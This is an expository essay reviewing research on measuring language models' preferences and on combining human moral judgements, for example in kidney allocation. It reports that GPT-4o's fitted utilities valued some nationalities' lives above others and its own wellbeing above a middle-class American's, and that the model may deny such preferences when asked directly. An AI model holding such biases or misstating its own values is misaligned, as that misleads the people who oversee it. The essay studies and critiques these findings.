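Anyone who calculates expected utility from a Thurstone model's numbers assumes that their scale is right for gambles. Mazeika and colleagues tested this assumption by including lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the language model's choices, as for any other option, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the utilities of the prizes.

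Suppose a model's choices give receiving $100 a utility of 0.6 and receiving nothing a utility of −0.4. A lottery with an even chance of each should then have a utility of 0.1. If the model's choices about the lottery give it a utility of 0.25, the error is 0.15. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error was smaller for more capable models. They found the same pattern for outcomes with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that outcome should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For outcomes of this kind, the correlation between capability and error was −0.68.

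A related test used short stories with two steps. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or slacks off, and then either gets it or burns out and leaves. If hard work leads to the good ending 70% of the time and slacking 20% of the time, and the endings are worth 1 and 0, then hard work should be worth 0.7 and slacking 0.2. The more capable models came closer to this pattern, and the fit was much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that capable models fill in plausible consequences when they read a short sentence.

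Both results are trends, so they show that more capable models come closer to expected utility than weaker ones, but not that they satisfy it. A 50–50 lottery is also an easy test, because a model that values the lottery anywhere near the midpoint between its two prizes will have a small error. Lotteries with very unequal odds are more revealing, since people's departures from the theory often involve very high or very low probabilities.

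### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The paper's best-known finding concerns how models trade off human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes that differed in the number of lives, $N$, and in whose lives they were, $X$. They then fitted a curve for each group:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

On such a curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives from one that has the same utility as a single life from the other. Suppose both curves have a slope $a$ of 0.5, and Japan's is higher by 1.15. One Japanese life has the same utility as $N$ American lives when $0.5 \ln N = 1.15$, so $N$ is about 10.

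By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life as much as the lives of roughly 10 Christians. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

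The rates depend heavily on the slope, though. With the gap between the curves fixed at 1.15, they would be:

| Slope of both curves | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 99 |

A flat slope means that the model's preferences depend little on the number of lives. The shoppers who offered about $80 to save either 2,000 or 20,000 birds showed the same insensitivity to scope. If they had also offered slightly more for swans than for ducks, this method would have valued one swan as highly as an enormous number of ducks. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a small preference between groups combined with insensitivity to numbers.

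One critic listed the steps in the procedure: collect single-letter replies, fit a bell curve to each outcome, fit a logarithmic curve to each country, and solve for the number at which two curves meet. He accepted that each step had a theoretical justification, but thought it was a large leap from there to claiming that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten lives for one. He thought the results were very little evidence of what the model would do if it faced such a trade.

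The wording of the question adds to this doubt. It describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model may treat them as news. News that ten patients have recovered in a country with good hospitals may be less remarkable than the same news from a country without them, even to someone who values all the patients equally. When another critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. A co-author of the paper replied that the new wording described different states of the world. But he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

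These results are compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found when they rephrased questions. They measured stability by the correlation between whole sets of utilities, which can stay high while the gap between two similar outcomes changes. If the utility gap between Japan and the United States shrank from 1.15 to 0.8, with slopes of 0.5, the exchange rate would fall from 10 to 5. I take the published rates as evidence that GPT-4o's quick answers favoured some nationalities over others, but not as estimates of how many lives it would trade.

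### Retraining a model towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to improve a model's preferences by replacing them with those of a simulated citizen assembly. A citizen assembly is a group of randomly selected members of the public who consider a political question together. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and labeled each one a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. Llama 3.3 70B then answered as each person. If four of the six chose option A, the model's target was a 67% preference for A.

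The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens did. The training objective also penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities. On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its preferences about US policies also became visibly less one-sided.

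The method clearly changes a model's answers, but the test was fairly easy. All the questions used the same 373 outcomes, so the test questions were new pairings of sentences that the model had already seen about 55 times each in training. A model that had learned each sentence's place in the assembly's ranking would do well without having learned anything about outcomes outside the list.

It is also unclear whose values the model learned. No real citizens took part, and the simulated ones only voted, whereas members of a real assembly hear each other's reasons. Six people are a small sample. If 60% of the population favours an option, a majority of six randomly chosen people will favour it only about 54% of the time. In the first version of the paper, a week earlier, Mazeika and colleagues used ten simulated citizens who discussed each question before voting, and training raised agreement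 from 41.7% to 79.6%. Before training, the same model agreed with one simulated assembly far more often than with the other. Several details changed between the versions, but the difference suggests that the training target depends a good deal on how researchers set up the simulation.

### Letting models decline to choose

The prompt in these experiments requires the model to choose. Benavoli and colleagues argued that an AI system should let people say that they can't compare two options, and researchers can let a model do the same. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. A model could pick one, say that the two were equal, or say that it depended. The share of answers in the last two categories ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

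Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on what is private and who is asking, so "it depends" is often the right answer to such a question. But some models gave neutral answers even when the question supplied the details. Mahajan and colleagues presented models with moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Small Mistral models were neutral in nearly all of them, while Llama models mostly chose an action. Developers often train models not to take sides on moral questions, so a neutral answer may reflect that training rather than a lack of preference.

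The models' stated values also matched their choices in the dilemmas better when the models could decline to pick between values. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values once by what the models stated and once by what they chose in the dilemmas. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation varied widely between models when both methods forced a choice. It rose when the models could give neutral answers about the values and the ranking ignored those answers, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The remaining answers apparently reflected real priorities.

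But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to around zero or below. Too few choices remained to rank the values, so the drop doesn't show that the models' values and choices conflict. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of those pairs, 12 are left, and it takes at least 15 to connect 16 values in a single ranking.

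The same models can therefore appear to have clear priorities or hardly any, depending on which replies the researcher allows. Mazeika and colleagues treated increasing decisiveness as a sign that larger models' preferences are more complete, but forced choices can't show this, because the model has to answer whether or not it has a ranking. Models may well choose neutral replies less often for the outcomes in that study than for abstract values, because many of those outcomes are easy to compare, such as receiving $10 or $500,000.

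### Offering models what they prefer

Preferences would matter most for safety if they affected what models do when nobody is asking about them. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions dropped the choice between options A and B, but they were still requests for a preference.

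Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more demanding test. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' preferences were as consistent as Mazeika and colleagues would expect.

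The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, compared each pair of pieces in both orders, and the majority decided which was better.

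Zhou and Ackerman repeated the comparison using prompts that differed in other ways, to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice if they did.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A direct appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
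| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In 8,400 comparisons, offering a model something it ranked highly made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement, while the appeal for effort produced a clear improvement in 25. The models did take account of what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse entries for harmful causes, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals.

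Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model. This is right for effort on writing tasks, where the narrow interval rules out all but a small effect, but a preference could show in other ways. Someone who would rather save ten children than ten pensioners might still work equally hard to save either group. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcomes were lives saved, so the models may have had good reason to try in both cases. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. Biased advice about where to send aid could do a lot of harm even if the models' effort did not change.

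### Separating preferences from poor decisions

A model's behaviour may also fail to match its stated preferences because it makes decisions badly. Suppose that several models share a fish stock. Taking extra fish now is worth 2 to one of them, and leaving the fish to breed is worth 3 to it later. It leaves the fish if it plans ahead, but if it gives later results only half their weight, leaving them is worth 1.5 and it takes them. An observer who assumes that it plans perfectly will then conclude that it doesn't care about the stock or the other models, although its preferences are the same in both cases.

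Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model values together with how it makes decisions. Their utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Further parameters describe how much the model discounts later results, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the action it values most, and how much it tends to repeat itself or choose at random. They fit the weights and parameters to choices in three games, in which players contribute to a common fund, try to avert a shared disaster or use a common resource.

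The weights that Abels and colleagues obtained from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. But a description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, and allowing for imperfect decisions made predictions more accurate than assuming perfect planning. So the models' behaviour has some stable structure that the standard tests don't capture. The estimates still depend on assumptions about how a model predicts the other players will act, because apparent selfishness could come from wrongly predicting that everyone else will be selfish.

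Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and the estimated weights broadly matched those priorities. This helps anyone who wants a model to represent a particular person, but it also means that a utility function fitted to a model's behaviour may describe the character in its instructions. *Utility Engineering* presented outcomes without assigning a persona, but a model might still answer as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to imitate.

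### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for preferences in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading. Mazeika and colleagues had models read one outcome at a time, then trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from this activity. For the smallest model, these estimates predicted choices little better than chance. For larger models, they predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

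The model reads each outcome without a rival option, so the information the probe finds must be present before anyone asks for a comparison. This counts against the idea that the ranking comes only from the wording of the forced choice. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose. A model that predicts text well has to represent that a character in a novel will be happier with $500,000 than with $10, and a probe could detect this even if the model had no preferences of its own.

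Researchers could test this by changing the activity that the probe reads and seeing what else changes. If raising an outcome's apparent utility made the model pick that outcome more often, the activity would be part of how it chooses. They could then repeat Zhou and Ackerman's competition with the altered model. If it wrote better essays for the newly favoured outcome, that would be much stronger evidence of a motive than any number of consistent A-or-B replies.

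## Kidney allocation: combining the judgements of many people

When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a language model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, they combined the members' opinions by counting six votes. Kidney transplant researchers have asked real people about life-and-death choices, and they also had to turn conflicting answers into a single set of numbers.

In a kidney exchange, each patient has a willing but medically incompatible donor, and a computer program looks for swaps between the pairs. The program is designed first to maximize the number of transplants, but often several sets of swaps would produce the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so the program needs a way to break the tie. In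 *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using the public's judgements to break such ties.

### From 28 choices to a weight for each patient

The researchers first asked 100 people online which characteristics should affect a patient's priority and which should not. The most popular were age (80 people for, 10 against), health habits such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

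Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who differed in these three respects. Each patient was 30 or 70, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. That makes eight kinds of patient, and everyone judged all 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose a patient with weight $w_A$ over one with weight $w_B$ with probability $w_A/(w_A + w_B)$. This is the usual formula with $w = e^u$.

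| Patient | Comparisons won | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

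The first weight is about four times the second, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean saving the first patient is four times as important. They therefore used the weights only to break ties, never to save one favoured patient instead of two others.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the program found a swap for about 62% of pairs whether or not it used the weights. With the weights, it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types were hard to match. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, made little difference, so the results depended on the order of the patients rather than the size of the gaps between their weights.

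The order in which patients are ranked can depend on the statistical model. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which age, drinking and cancer each had a separate effect on a patient's score. In that version, the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer ranked above the 70-year-old with neither problem, with weights of 0.089 and 0.038. When they fitted a weight directly to each kind of patient, the 70-year-old ranked higher.

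### Asking the same people again

A single survey can't show whether people would give the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. They analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two experiments. On three easy pairs, almost everyone kept to the same answer. On three pairs that divided the group, people departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice.

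Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar rates among 404 people, who departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time on average. About 1,400 people started the study, but the analysis includes only those who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. If careless people were more likely to drop out, the true rates are higher.

Random utility models predict that people will change their answers most often when two options are nearly tied, and both studies found this. Inattention seems a poor explanation for these changes, because Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones.

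Some people also seemed to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. People whose answers and models were both steady came to rely on fewer characteristics over time. They may have been tired or working out what mattered to them, like the students who developed stable preferences about unpleasant noises. An AI developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell from choices alone which is happening. Models trained on a person's earlier answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and models were both unsteady than for the steady group.

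However, a fitted model can change even when the person doesn't. Boerstler and colleagues compared models from different sessions and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs. For an artificial respondent who always followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89%. So about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement could come from fitting a model to 60 answers.

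### When adaptive questions stop helping

Unstable answers cause more trouble when each question depends on the previous ones. The prenatal interviews chose questions by value of information, which saved time but assumed that early answers would remain true. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this risk on simulated respondents. One program asked random questions. Two others used the answers so far to choose questions that should be informative about the respondent's weights.

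Some respondents changed their weights partway through, for instance by ignoring all but one characteristic. With five characteristics, the better adaptive program usually recovered and overtook random questioning within 20 questions. With ten characteristics and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive programs often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50-question interview. Their early questions had refined weights that the respondent no longer used.

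The better adaptive program still beat random questions when respondents had fixed weights but made mistakes on close calls, but its advantage largely disappeared when their weights varied from one question to the next. Adaptive questions also helped little when respondents followed if-then rules but the program assumed a weighted sum. Real respondents may do all of these things at once, so a researcher could mix in some random questions and repeat a few early ones before trusting an adaptive interview.

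### Modelling the rules people use

The if-then rules are realistic. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans, ten of whom used thresholds or otherwise treated a characteristic in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

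In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that first transforms each patient characteristic, for example by applying a threshold, and then adds up the results and compares the patients. For one participant, the fitted model gave a lot of weight to having one dependant instead of none, but little to having two instead of one. The years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients without dependants.

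The new model predicted 90% of choices in each of the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, while an ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% and 89%. The new model is barely more accurate, so its main benefit is that people can inspect the fitted rules and say whether they recognise them. It recovered thresholds that the weighted sum missed when tested on artificial respondents, whose rules the researchers knew. A good fit to real participants' choices doesn't prove that they reason by the fitted rules.

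Sometimes the faithful answer is that the person is undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on kidney choices. Further training on human answers improved the models' agreement with people and made them express indecision more often, but they still didn't express it in the right cases.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even a perfect model of every respondent would leave open how to combine them. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known answer in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group goes along with its members whenever none of them disagrees. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

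$$U = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \ldots + a_n u_n$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ann's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to 100, equal weights would give Bob a hundred times as much influence, although the choice of scale was arbitrary. To set fair weights, someone has to compare how much the outcomes matter to Ann with how much they matter to Bob, and a standard gamble can't measure this. Analysts often set everyone's best outcome to 1 and everyone's worst to 0. Equal weights then give a person who hardly cares which patient gets the kidney as much influence as a person whose daughter is one of the patients.

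Harsanyi also took the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so everybody shares them. That is reasonable for a coin toss or for an operation with a long record. When an outcome is unfamiliar, people have few records to base their probabilities on, so their probabilities may differ. They may then agree on an action only because their differences over probabilities and over values offset each other.

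Suppose Ann and Bob run a transplant centre and are considering a new matching program. Nobody knows yet whether it will favour young patients or those who have waited longest. Ann wants to favour the young, and Bob wants to favour those who have waited longest. Each is 90% sure that the program will favour their preferred group.

| | If it favours the young | If it favours long waits | Expected utility by own beliefs |
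|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −12 | +7.8 |
| Bob | −12 | +10 | +7.8 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both directors vote for the program. But if their utilities are comparable and count equally, the total is −2 whatever the program does, so the expected total is −2 under any probability they might come to share. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". In 2004, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that a group should have to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the group's probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utility is a weighted sum of their utilities. The centre would then reject the program, although both directors want it.

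### What pooled comparisons measure

People who share all their beliefs can still differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1, and the other 40% prefer B by 1.0, on a scale that allows comparison. On average, A is better by

$$0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 1.0 = -0.34$$

so B has the higher average utility. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. RLHF usually pools the raters' choices and fits one reward function, which would put A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

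Inconsistent raters would give a better result here. If each rater chose by the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, the first group would pick A 52% of the time, while the second would pick B 73% of the time. A would then win 42% of comparisons overall, and the fitted reward would favour B. Inconsistent choices can show that a preference is weak, but they can also come from confusion, and the developer would need to know which.

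With more than two options, the reward function follows a voting rule that the developer may not have intended. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that reward models trained on pooled feedback rank options by Borda count, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had, so if raters compare every pair equally often, options with more wins get higher rewards. The "comparisons won" column for the kidney patients is in effect a Borda count expressed as a percentage, and the fitted weights have the same order.

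Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change which option wins a Borda count. Suppose the 60% rank three answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for an overall share of 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an overall share of 70%. B now has the highest reward, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. A developer's choice of answers to compare can therefore affect which one the system learns to give.

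### Ways to combine people's judgements

The transplant centre could start by asking Ann and Bob what they expect the program to do and, separately, how good each result would be. The kidney surveys differ in how well they separate these questions. Someone who passed over a patient with "skin cancer in remission" might have expected the patient to die soon or had some other reason. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving people making these judgements expert advice about the prognosis. In their 2025 stability study, Keswani and colleagues told respondents how many years of life each patient would gain and how likely the body was to reject the kidney. Doctors can supply such figures for transplants because they have records. Experts on a new AI system may disagree as much as Ann and Bob do, but their disagreement would at least be visible.

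Asking separate questions doesn't settle how to combine conflicting values. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same 289 people's answers to estimate a distribution of weights instead of a single set. The program drew one set of weights at random from this distribution whenever a new pair joined the exchange, so less common views sometimes prevailed. She then recorded the rank of each matched patient's type under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median of the average ranks was 3.24, compared with 3.66 for a single set of weights and 4.06 when the program treated all patients equally. The number of transplants was about the same.

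The test favoured the new method because it judged the matches by the same random draws that the method was trying to satisfy. The method gives minorities some influence, which a single set of weights may not. But it represents only how common each view is, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 40% who feel ten times as strongly. Counting strength of feeling would require utilities that can be compared between people, and people would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew stronger feelings counted for more.

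Discussion before a vote could help with both beliefs and values. Ann and Bob would soon discover that they expected opposite things from the program. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about missing reasons to disagreements between groups. A preference model can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, but not that the first wants to protect democratic debate and the second people's dignity. The four interviewees who changed their opinions about kidney allocation show that talking through a choice can alter it. But they were talking to a researcher, not to people who disagreed with them, and none of the kidney studies compared votes before and after a group discussion.

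AI developers have also asked the public about general rules rather than individual cases. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and performed about as well on other tasks. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that the participants mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't.

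In both projects the company decided how to run the consultation and what to do with the results. Many people may also support a rule but disagree about what it means. Edelman and colleagues warn that developers who write values as plain text may end up with political slogans or vague principles that fail in new situations. They would rather record values with the reasons behind them, but concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

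A developer could borrow two checks from the kidney research. It could show people how a rule would apply to particular conversations and ask them again two weeks later. It could also ask what they expect the rule to do once millions of people use the system. If supporters expected opposite effects and each welcomed the one they expected, the developer would know not to treat their votes as agreement.
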